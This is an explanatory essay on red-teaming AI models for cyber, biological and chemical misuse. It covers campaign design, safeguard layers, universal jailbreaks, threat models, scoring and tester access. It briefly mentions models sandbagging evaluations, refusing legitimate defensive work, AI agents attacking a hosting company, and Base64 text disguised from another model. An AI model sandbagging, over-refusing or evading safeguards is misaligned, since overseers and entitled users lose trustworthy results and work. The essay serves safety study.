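# Red-teaming AI models for misuse: scope, methods, limits and effect on releases

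## What red-teaming for misuse is

Red-teaming is the deliberate search, by people or programs acting as adversaries, for ways to make a system fail or cause harm. Misuse is the use of an AI model by a person who intends harm, as opposed to accidents or harm that comes from the model's own aims. Red-teaming for misuse therefore means trying to get a model's help with tasks such as building a weapon or breaking into a computer network, before someone who intends harm does. AI companies use their own staff and outside testers, including government institutes. They publish some of their findings in a system card, the report on testing, safeguards and risks released with a new model.

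For example, before OpenAI released its language model GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tried to get past the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI supplied a list of malicious requests. After six hours of expert work, the institute had a technique that got forbidden answers to every request on the list, including in long sessions where the model works through a task with software tools. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company then changed the safeguards several times, but the institute could not check whether the final setup held because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI adds that the final setup blocked every verified high-severity attack from its other outside tests.

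People in the field call a search with a set scope, team, model version and period a campaign. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) divides a campaign into four steps. First, the company picks testers to suit its open questions and its threat models, which describe who might cause which harm and how the model would help. Second, it decides which version of the model the testers get. Third, it gives them an interface, instructions and a format for their notes. Fourth, it sorts the results and turns some of them into repeatable tests. The record of a finding usually includes the prompt and the answer (or the whole conversation), the type of harm, a risk level and the tester's reasons for that level. Someone at the company still has to decide whether the answer broke a policy, and sometimes no policy covers it.

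### Origins

Red-teaming began in military war-gaming, where a red team played the enemy to expose weak points in a plan. Computer security later adopted the practice, using red teams to simulate break-ins. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces this history and argues that it left AI testers with a narrow idea of danger, so they look for a hostile actor and neglect harms that occur without one, such as a model reinforcing racial stereotypes. This criticism is fair for AI safety testing in general, but it applies much less to misuse testing, which by definition involves a hostile actor.

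*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large study by the AI company Anthropic, in which 324 US crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to say harmful things. For each attempt, the worker wrote down a plan of attack and then chatted with the assistant, usually for one to four turns, picking the more harmful of two possible answers at each turn. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers left the definition of "harmful" to the workers and used their choices between answers to train a second model that scores answers for harmlessness.

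"Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms" compared four types of model at three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless were harder to attack at larger sizes, but the other three types showed no such trend. About 80 percent of the attacks came from roughly 50 people, so the collection mostly reflects the ideas of a small group. The researchers did not know these people's expertise.

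In the same year, OpenAI took a different approach with DALL-E 2, an image generator, and brought in outside experts chosen by field. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers of OpenAI's DALL-E systems found a class of wordings that got sexually explicit images past the filters, and that OpenAI strengthened the filters before deployment. Crowdworkers can show that a chatbot is easy to provoke into insults, but few could judge whether an answer about a pathogen or a software flaw would really help an attacker. This is one reason the choice of testers matters so much more now.

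### Can the model do it, and can a user get it?

A campaign may test whether the model can do a harmful task, whether its safeguards stop users from getting it to do so, or both. Testers who confuse the two can draw badly wrong conclusions, because a model that refuses a request looks much like one that could not have carried it out.

For that reason OpenAI gave UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the same two versions of GPT-5.5, one close to the launch version and one that refused fewer cyber requests. CAISI's experts probed the near-launch version and switched to the more compliant one when they ran into refusals. The findings on the model's skill and its safeguards have to be read together, because a hole in the safeguards matters little if the model has little skill at cyberattacks. Preventing misuse of a highly skilled model depends almost entirely on its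 safeguards.

Those safeguards come in layers:

- Refusal training teaches the model itself to turn down harmful requests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse clear requests for help with deploying malware or stealing credentials, for example.
- Classifiers are separate automated systems that check requests and answers. OpenAI uses a fast one to spot anything about cybersecurity, and passes what it catches to a slower reasoning model that can block the answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), two of the three models in that later family also have classifiers that read the model's internal activity and can pause an answer halfway through.
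- Account monitoring looks for patterns across a user's conversations. OpenAI may send a suspicious account to human review, restrict it or ban it.
- Access limits reserve the riskiest abilities for vetted users, such as security professionals who have verified their identity.

The list of safeguards varies slightly between writers. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the research organisation GovAI, adds filtering dangerous material out of the training data. It also counts testing before release as a safeguard, because the results shape the other safeguards.

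Cybersecurity is the hardest area for classifiers because so much of it is dual use, meaning it helps both attackers and defenders. For Claude Fable 5, a model it launched, withdrew and brought back in mid-2026, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited, which includes ransomware; high-risk, which includes writing working exploits; low-risk, which includes scanning publicly accessible systems; and benign, which includes routine patching. Anthropic also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. When Fable 5's biology classifiers block a request, Anthropic sends it to a less capable model instead.

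A test result means little unless one knows which layers were switched on, because they work together. In the biology tests of GPT-5.5, persistent experts got the model to produce answers it should have refused, but the classifier behind it caught the high-priority cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that attacks on the bare model measure only one layer. Testers can also examine the layers separately. When UK AISI examined OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI switched off selected protections so that the institute could probe the rest one at a time.

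### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks work for one request but fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works for a whole class of harmful requests, so the attacker doesn't need a new trick for each one.

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. OpenAI argues that needing a separate jailbreak for each exchange would greatly increase the attacker's effort and lower the quality of the work. An attacker with a universal jailbreak can reuse it in every exchange, and the model may not perform any worse. OpenAI's automated search found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, and OpenAI tested it with blocking switched off on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The model solved 83.0 percent of the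 tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it.

The term "universal jailbreak" is used loosely, so two companies could both report that nobody found one and mean rather different things. UK AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every request in one list drawn up by OpenAI. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI counted an attack as universal, at least on a first pass, if it worked on multiple examples. Anthropic reserves the term for a method that gets past the safeguards very broadly.

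### What red-teaming is not

Writers often confuse red-teaming with several similar kinds of testing and oversight. The differences are easiest to see when all of them are applied to the same harm, in this case help with a cyberattack.

| Activity | The question about help with a cyberattack |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Can a determined adversary get the help, and by what route? |
| Fixed benchmark | How does this model score on a set list of tasks or known attacks, next to other models? |
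| Capability evaluation | How much of an attack can the model carry out? |
| Uplift study | Do people get further with the model than with the tools they already have? |
| Audit | Did the developer do the tests and install the safeguards that it describes? |
| Monitoring after release | Who is asking for such help now, and are they getting it? |

In a benchmark, only the model changes. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 on 34 challenges from CVE-Bench, in which a model must find and exploit real flaws in web applications, and could compare the score with those of earlier models. Testers can also build a benchmark from jailbreaks. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of attack prompts that attacker models had written to break earlier GPT models, so those earlier models naturally did worse on it. A high score on such a set is evidence about old attacks. OpenAI therefore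 ran a second test, which was much closer to red-teaming because the attackers could read the model's answers and change their approach. The model passed only if it withstood every attempt.

Capability evaluations do not include an adversary. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated company network, using a 32-step attack that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network lacked many of the defences that real ones have, so the result did not prove that the model could break into a well-run company. Five months later, OpenAI judged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Such findings make it urgent to know whether the safeguards hold, but they do not show whether they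 do.

In an uplift study, researchers would give one group of people the model and another group ordinary tools, then compare how far each gets against a practice network. This costs far more than running a model on puzzles, and people often rely on judgement instead. Irregular, a security company, concluded from GPT-5.5's results in its challenge suites that the model gives significant uplift to novice and moderately skilled attackers. That may well be right, but Irregular inferred the effect on people from tests of the model.

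An audit examines the company. After a fault kept UK AISI from checking GPT-5.5's final safeguards, for example, an auditor would try to find out whether customers got the same version that the testers saw. Red-teamers who see only the model can rarely tell. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper published by GovAI, argues for assessments that examine a company's internal systems and practices.

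Monitoring differs from red-teaming in that the adversaries are real. Timing distinguishes the two less reliably, because red-teaming no longer stops at release. OpenAI committed to running automated attacks on GPT-5.6 for as long as the model is in use. The other distinctions are not strict either. Ahmad and colleagues recommend turning red-teamers' prompts into automated tests, so the prompts from one campaign become part of a later benchmark.

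### Practitioners' own definitions

Even people who do red-teaming disagree about what it is. Ganguli and colleagues used the term for both attacking a model and then updating it to fix the problems found. A 2023 US executive order defined it as a structured effort to find flaws, most often by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) defines it as the structured exploration of a new system's risks by people or AI, which doesn't require an adversary. Under that definition, testers were red-teaming when they noticed that GPT-4o, a model that can speak, sometimes imitated the user's voice unprompted, even though nobody had misused it.

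Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of attack prompts. Twenty of them described red-teaming as a search through a space of possible prompts far too large to cover. They cared about attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce the harmful result), coverage (how much of the space they had searched) and variety. The other two saw it as detecting bad content, and graded their work against examples that people had labelled as harmful. Someone who searches and finds nothing still has to consider what they missed, while someone working from labelled examples can calculate an error rate and stop.

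The researchers attribute the split to training, saying that the searchers came from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. This seems shaky because only four of the 22 interviewees named machine learning or reinforcement learning as their background. The 20-to-2 count is also a poor guide to the teams that test new models before release. Fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry. The recruiters had excluded work on security exploits and code generation, where much of the testing for cyber misuse happens. Nineteen of the 22 studied single prompts, whereas the attacks that OpenAI fears most take hundreds of turns.

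## Choosing which misuse scenarios to test

No team can try every harmful request, so someone has to decide before a campaign starts which kinds of misuse to test for. Developers can do this with a threat model, a tool borrowed from computer security. A useful threat model specifies an actor, the actor's resources, a goal, the steps toward it, and the step at which an AI model would help.

The most important part of a scenario is the step where the model would help. The model adds little if the actor could manage that step with a search engine or would fail at a later step anyway. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, recommends in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) looking for bottlenecks, the steps that present the biggest obstacles to attackers. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*,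 from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that testers should state what would change if the model removed the bottleneck, such as the attack's speed, its scale or the expertise it requires.

Companies are often vague about who the attacker would be. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' published safety policies. Magic, an AI coding company, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. But Microsoft's section on cyberattacks referred to "low-skilled" actors without saying what they can do, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no actor.

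This vagueness makes tests hard to design and compare. Testers have to decide whether to give the model five attempts at a task or a hundred, which depends on how much time and money the attacker has. Zhang proposes that developers settle six attributes before testing: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Writing these down takes little effort. Without them, two companies that both tested for "novice attackers" may have had quite different people in mind.

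### A worked example

Suppose a developer is worried about three people with ordinary computer skills, two months and $5,000, who want to steal a company's customer records and threaten to publish them unless the company pays.

The developer first has to decide whether to include this scenario in the campaign. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) faced the same choice in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which estimates how much damage AI-assisted attacks could do. They combined types of actor, target and attack method, then kept the combinations that were common in the past, realistic for that actor, likely to benefit from AI, and not too similar to one another. This left nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. One of them, data theft and extortion by a small-scale criminal, is close to the example.

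Under the realism rule, Murray and colleagues dropped hobbyist attacks on critical infrastructure, because hobbyists generally can't carry them out. But a red team would want to know if an AI model changed that. The researchers partly make up for this omission by pairing some scenarios, so that the same type of attacker goes after a small target and a large one, to test whether AI makes the larger attack feasible.

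Next, the developer breaks the attack into steps. Murray and colleagues used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, from gathering information to causing damage. Five rough steps are enough here.

| Step | Could the group do it without AI? | Task for the testers |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a company and learn about it | Yes, slowly | Compare the model's research on a made-up company with ordinary web searches |
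| Get into its network | Sometimes, with bought passwords or a trick | See whether the model can break into a practice web application |
| Get from the first computer to the records | Probably not | Start the model inside a practice network and measure how far it gets |
| Copy the records out unnoticed | Probably not | Check whether the model can help avoid the practice network's monitoring |
| Demand payment | Yes | Check briefly whether the model refuses |

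The middle column is a guess about an imaginary group. A real team would base its estimates on past attacks and on interviews or workshops with security professionals. If the guess is right, most of the testing should focus on moving through the network and hiding the theft, the steps where the group would get stuck without help.

The testers should run each task both on a version of the model that rarely refuses and on one with its safeguards on. A security expert who plays a novice should not correct the model's mistakes, because real novices wouldn't notice them. The testers also need a budget, a deadline and a number of attempts that are realistic for the group they are imitating.

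The Frontier Model Forum suggests a similar list of tasks for cyber misuse in general: planning an attack, finding an unknown flaw, writing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a system, and attacking a well-defended target without human help. A model that could reliably do the last of these would remove all the bottlenecks, so the group's lack of skill would hardly matter.

Novices may not be the right attackers to focus on. The Forum notes that company frameworks mostly focus on low-skilled attackers and generally include little about well-funded expert groups, who could do the most harm. Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI systems of 2025 raised the risk in seven of their nine scenarios and did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. They got these estimates from human experts and from language models playing experts, and advise against basing decisions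 on the exact numbers. Still, the estimates are a reason to include at least one skilled attacker in the test scenarios.

The Forum also leaves open how to count small amounts of help to many people. A model that makes 10,000 novices slightly more dangerous could create a serious problem for defenders, even if the help it gives each novice may seem too small to be worth testing.

### Why chemical, biological and cyber misuse come first

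A company has to choose broad areas to test before anyone can write a detailed threat model. OpenAI pairs each area with motivating questions, which Ahmad and colleagues sum up as "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For cybersecurity, testers ask what the model can do for attackers and defenders, and where it changes the speed, accuracy, cost or expertise involved. They also ask about particular uses, such as finding software flaws or writing phishing messages aimed at one person. OpenAI's staff usually choose the initial areas because they have seen the early test results, and outside experts then refine or widen the selection.

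The areas to test depend on the product. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it focused more on misleading images and bias. Areas this broad are good for exploring a new model, but a campaign also needs threat models to define which attacker a tester should play and how much help is too much.

Chemical, biological and cyber misuse dominate testing partly because of how companies choose which risks to prepare for. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company tracks risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, classes an incident as severe if it kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A biological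 attack could easily exceed those thresholds, and OpenAI puts biology ahead of chemistry because the worst biological cases would be more severe.

OpenAI does little testing for nuclear weapons, even though they could kill far more than 50 people. Building one takes fissile material and specialised equipment, and much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so a company can't fully study the threat outside a classified setting. For large-scale manipulation, such as election interference, OpenAI thinks monitoring after release works better than testing before it.

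Cyberattacks are comparatively easy to test, because researchers can safely let a model attack a practice network, and testing them has become more urgent. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, which was then unreleased. Governments concentrate on the same areas. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article in West Point's terrorism journal, CTC Sentinel, reports that CAISI's testing agreements with the major AI companies cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

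I would be wary of one of OpenAI's criteria, "measurable".

 If companies prepare only for harms that they can already measure, nobody has much reason to develop tests for the others.

### Dual use and the four categories of cyber use

Even a careful threat model doesn't determine which dual-use requests an AI model should refuse. Anthropic's four categories for Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers are one attempt to specify which ones.

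| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wants to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, self-spreading malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, working exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
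| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

The categories depend on how much a technique helps attackers compared with defenders. Security teams regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as getting around antivirus software, to test their own systems. Anthropic blocks these techniques anyway because they often appear in real attacks and can do a lot of harm. For high-risk requests, legitimate users differ from criminals in who they are and whether they have permission, and a classifier usually can't verify either from a conversation.

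Finding software flaws is the hardest case, because it falls into more than one category. Anthropic wants to allow most of it because it thinks defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds and reports a flaw. The exception is finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. Turning a flaw into a working exploit is high-risk even if others can do it too.

This line makes sense in principle, since blocking Fable 5 from finding a flaw that a free model can find would mostly hurt defenders. But it is hard to test, because when another company releases a better model, some requests move from high-risk to low-risk even though Fable 5 hasn't changed. Red-teamers therefore have to run the same tasks on rival models and repeat the comparison as new ones come out. Applying the line is even harder for the classifier, because a request to check code for flaws looks the same whether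 the code contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only a top expert would spot.

Another way to draw the boundary, proposed in Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, is to judge a request by several properties. These include how much harm an attacker could do with the answer, how much expertise the answer contains, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for such things. Considering how often legitimate users ask seems particularly useful, because blocking a rare request disrupts defenders much less than blocking part of their daily work. The properties can still support opposite decisions about the same request, and a company then has to decide how much risk it will accept.

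### Scoring the request and the answer separately

Testing the boundary requires a scoring method that captures mistakes on both sides of it. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the method used by Scale AI, a company that sells red-teaming to AI developers. Before testing, Scale writes down what it will test (eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate) and how it will score the results.

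Graders first score what the user asked for, without looking at the model's answer. Otherwise they judge the same request as more malicious when the answer is dangerous than when it is harmless. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. For example, a user who gets working code only has to find a target, while a user who gets an explanation also has to write the code.

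The two scores together determine how serious the failure is. If a user asks for help checking their own code and the model produces a working attack tool, Scale records a medium-severity finding. If the user names a victim, the same tool is a critical finding, and even a description of a method counts as a failure. Graders score the whole conversation, so three answers that look harmless separately but together make a working tool are scored as a working tool.

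Scale also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Its testers write each topic in four ways, from harmless to dangerous, and check that the model gets more cautious as the risk rises. This catches models that react to alarming words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,390 real-world examples to study models that refuse authorised defensive work because it sounds like an attack. Most safety benchmarks treat every refusal as a success, according to Scale Labs, the company's research arm, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on them.

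One weakness of this method is that graders often can't know whose code it is. Scale tells them to ignore cover stories, such as a user's claim to be a professional tester, and to score what the request asks for. But "check my own code" is also a claim that anyone can make. Graders who judge by the text alone will mistake some criminals for owners and some genuine testers for criminals. Scoring rules can make graders consistent, but only checks on users' identity and permission can prevent these errors.

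### What a scope leaves out

Fraud is the clearest gap in the cyber categories. Anthropic's cyber classifiers for Fable 5 don't cover scams that involve no malware or other hacking. They cover a fake invoice that installs malware, but not one that only persuades an employee to pay the wrong account. Separate classifiers block some out-of-scope activities, though Anthropic doesn't say which.

Criminal misuse doesn't follow this division. In August 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* described an operation in Poipet, Cambodia, that used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers scams, surveillance of dissidents and influence operations alongside cyberattacks and biological misuse. As of January 2026, Meta treated widespread damage from fraud as a severe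 cyber risk, the only member of the Frontier Model Forum to list such a threshold in the Forum's comparison. Murray and colleagues could not find a suitable benchmark for social engineering, which means deceiving people into handing over money or access.

The usual criteria for severe risk also favour sudden disasters. A scam that takes $1,000 from each of two million people costs $2 billion, twice OpenAI's damage figure, but the losses build up over many months and no single incident comes close to that figure. Reserving expensive expert testing for catastrophes and catching scams through monitoring may be reasonable. But when expert testing finds no problems, the public learns very little about the kind of misuse they are most likely to meet.

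Tests organized by category can also miss terrorism. CTC Sentinel (2026) points out that governments and companies seem to assume that tests for cyber, biological and chemical misuse cover it. Many attacks, however, require neither biological weapons nor hacking, and there appear to be no plans to systematically measure how models respond to requests for help with terrorist attacks.

Another gap is misuse that is spread over many small steps. A threat model built around one bottleneck works well if attackers need help mainly at that point. In its September report, Anthropic argues that the danger in real cyber operations comes less from AI-written exploits than from AI speeding up the entire attack. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that orchestration now distinguishes high-risk attackers from low-risk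 ones better than technical skill does. That analysis covers only attackers Anthropic caught, and the cyber cases in the September report involved models weaker than Fable 5. But if the pattern holds, testers who check each step of the worked example separately could miss the model's main benefit to the group, which is coordinating the steps.

Languages and regions matter for similar reasons. A fake police message has to sound like the police in the victim's country, and a tester from elsewhere may not be able to judge whether it would fool anyone. Ahmad and colleagues include languages and location among the things to consider when choosing testers. A company that writes its threat models around English-speaking attackers and American targets may never notice that it needs testers who know other languages and regions.

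No list of scenarios can include harms that nobody has imagined, so OpenAI gives some testers open-ended instructions and lets them explore. Testers working this way discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. OpenAI then tested whether the model could disguise a text so that another model could read it. Testers with open-ended instructions may spend most of their time on things that turn out not to matter, but testing only known scenarios is unlikely to lead to such a discovery.

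### How the wording of instructions changes what testers find

Once a team has chosen its scenarios, it has to explain them to the testers, and the wording matters. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 examples of red-teaming, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. Some defined harm in detail, while others left testers to define it themselves.

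The researchers then ran an experiment using an AI model as the attacker. They took instructions from five real exercises by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and UK AISI. A model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) and three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the category, the middle one specified loss of life, and the narrowest added instructions for making a particular poison.

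This produced 45 sets of instructions. The attacker wrote 100 prompts from each set, refined them automatically and tried them on five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Another AI model judged whether the answers were harmful enough to act on. Removing failed responses left 20,812 results.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Description of the harm: broad, medium, narrow | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
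| Length: short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Examples: with, without | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| Definition of harm: with, without | 15.1%, 18.7% |

The averages combine very different results across harms and models. More detail led to more successful attacks only for psychological harm, where the success rate rose from 20.7 percent with the broadest instructions to 22.7 percent with the narrowest. For physical harm, it fell from 14.6 to 12.5 percent. The drop was much steeper on GLM-5.2, the largest target, from 13.9 to 5.3 percent. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm triggered the model's refusals, which vaguer requests avoided.

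Overall, switching the kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for switching the target model. The main patterns also appeared when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker and as a target.

The evidence is stronger for the effects of the kind of harm and the level of detail, which the researchers varied deliberately, than for the effects of examples and definitions. Whether the instructions contained examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals they came from, so something else about those originals could explain the difference. The study also had no human testers, who might respond differently to the same wording, and it didn't test cyber misuse as a category.

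Broad instructions let the attacker pursue easier and milder harms, which count the same as severe ones in the success rate, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean a more useful test. A company worried about a particular poison learns more from a 5 percent success rate on that poison than from a 14 percent rate on physical harm in general.

Feffer and colleagues recommend that companies publish their instructions to testers, or at least describe them where the full text could help attackers. This would take little effort. When a company reports that few attacks succeeded, readers could see whether it had asked its testers to look for the harms that concern those readers.

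## Who tests, and what access they get

Good instructions help little if testers can't judge the model's answers or have a different version from the one the public will get. Outside testers depend on the developer they are checking, which usually decides who tests, which version they see and how much they may publish.

### Kinds of tester

| Tester | Best placed to find | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
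| The developer's own staff | Problems early in training, and weak points that only someone who knows the safeguards' design would try | They may share the designers' blind spots, and their employer wants to release the model |
| Contracted experts | Answers that would really help someone working in their field | Many have little practice at attacking AI models |
| Specialist firms | Weaknesses that take skilled attackers and purpose-built practice networks to expose | They need developers' contracts and goodwill |
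| Government institutes | Threats that call for security knowledge a company lacks | They usually need the company's cooperation to test before release |
| Bug-bounty hunters | Jailbreaks that nobody inside the company thought of | They mostly see the finished product, and their failed attempts go unrecorded |
| Assessors placed inside a company | Gaps between what the company says it does and what it does | The company agrees the scope and can redact the report |

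Internal teams usually test a model first, and sometimes only they can test it. Ahmad and colleagues note that a company may be unable to share material with outsiders for legal or commercial reasons.

Experts are most useful where other people can't tell a dangerous answer from a wrong one. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of specialists who worked through their own biological scenarios from start to finish, as part of OpenAI's assessments of ChatGPT Agent and, later, GPT-5. They used a helpful-only model, which answers any request, however harmful. They then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI doesn't call this red-teaming, because the panel was judging the model's abilities and had no safeguards to attack. The novice scores are less reliable than the expert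 ones, since experts often forget which steps beginners get stuck on.

Outsiders sometimes can't run a test themselves. When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the model to be dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. This required large-scale training runs that few organisations outside the major AI companies could manage, so OpenAI did the retraining itself and spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside assessors, who recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some of them and published its reasons for rejecting the rest. Reviewers can catch a badly designed experiment this way, but they still have to trust that the company carried it out as described.

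Government institutes concentrate on the most severe harms. UK AISI prioritizes chemical, biological and cyber misuse, much as CAISI does in its agreements with US companies. Government staff can also hold security clearances, which matters for questions about nuclear weapons.

Bug bounties pay members of the public for successful attacks. They attract many people with different ideas, which is hard to arrange any other way. But a bounty that nobody claims is difficult to interpret, because the company may not know how many people tried, how skilled they were or how much effort they made.

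*Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) presents Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which brings universities, independent researchers and regional experts into the company's testing. Regional experts could judge, for example, whether a fake police message would fool anyone in the victim's country. How much these outside testers find will depend on what Microsoft lets them test. A tester who can use only the public chatbot can show that it writes a convincing scam, but not which safeguard should have stopped it.

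### Four levels of access

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four levels of access to a model. Suppose testers want to know whether the small extortion group from the earlier example could get help breaking into a company's network.

The earliest version testers can get is a snapshot of the model without safeguards. Testing it gives the developer an early idea of what the model can do, while there is still time to change the later training. But the snapshot may not have gone through post-training, the stage that makes a model useful as an assistant, so it is harder to use and often performs worse than the finished model. If it fails to break into a practice network, the released model might still succeed. Developers may also need staff and computing power to set up these snapshots for testing.

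A helpful-only model largely avoids this problem, because it has been through post-training but doesn't refuse requests. It is therefore a much better guide to what the extortionists would get from a successful jailbreak. OpenAI has let outside testers in cybersecurity and biology use models both with and without safeguards.

The next level of access is a pre-release model with some safeguards, typically refusal training. Testers can find out whether the model itself refuses the group's requests and what skills post-training has added. They can't find out whether the group would succeed against the final product, where a classifier might catch a request that the model accepts.

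Developers can also give testers a pre-release model with system-level safeguards such as classifiers. This is usually the closest anyone can get to testing the product before launch, but it may still lack the company's systems for detecting and banning abusive users. A tester who sends 300 malicious requests over a week learns which ones get through, but not whether the company would have banned a real criminal on the second day.

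Only the released product has all the safeguards switched on, including enforcement. Tests of the released product are therefore the most realistic, but they happen after malicious users, such as extortionists, also have access.

Testers with direct access through code can send thousands of requests automatically, while those using the ordinary chat window see what a typical user would. OpenAI has also built tools that display several answers side by side. Some outside organisations could read GPT-5's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. This can help them spot sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test and so makes a capability result falsely reassuring.

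Outside testers often get much less access than this. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limited access, limited information and short deadlines make external tests less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it, so companies can largely decide for themselves what access to give.

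### Too early or too late

If testers get access early in development, the model they examine will change. The developer may fix a weakness before anyone reads the report on it, or further training may add a skill that the tested version lacked. Later access lets them test something close to the real product but leaves little time to act on the results. If they find a serious weakness two days before launch, the company must either postpone the release or go ahead with a known weakness.

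Until recently, outside testers often got only the final version of a model shortly before release, according to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Apollo argues that testing this late could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

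This argument is strong for models that act against their developers' wishes, because they can do damage inside the company long before release. It is weaker for misuse, because criminals generally can't use a model until the company releases it or somebody steals it, and they will face the final safeguards. For misuse, it makes most sense to test a model's skills early and its safeguards late, with enough time left to fix them.

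Testing both an early and a final version is a partial solution. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies on safety, that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints (saved versions from training) as well as the final launch candidates. Testers can develop attacks on an early version and repeat the most effective ones on the final version. This works only if the final version they receive is in working order, and the one UK AISI received when it tried to check GPT-5.5's final safeguards was not.

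Even a well-timed test can go out of date without the company changing the model. UK AISI points out that outsiders can change what users get from a model by publishing new software for running it as an agent, or new ways around its safeguards. Earlier results may then understate the risk of misuse.

### What independence requires

An independent tester needs some control over which requests are tested. UK AISI got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every request in a list from OpenAI. That result was strong evidence against the safeguards because the company had chosen the requests itself. If the institute had failed, the result would have been less informative, because the list might have left out the requests on which the safeguards were weakest. OpenAI says it lets outside laboratories use their own methods in open-ended tests.

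Testers also need enough time, and pay that doesn't depend on pleasing the company. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, although some decline, and it never ties payment to the results. But a firm that hopes for another contract next year still has a reason to soften its criticism. Ahmad and colleagues mention a less obvious conflict of interest, that early access can give testers a head start in their own research or business.

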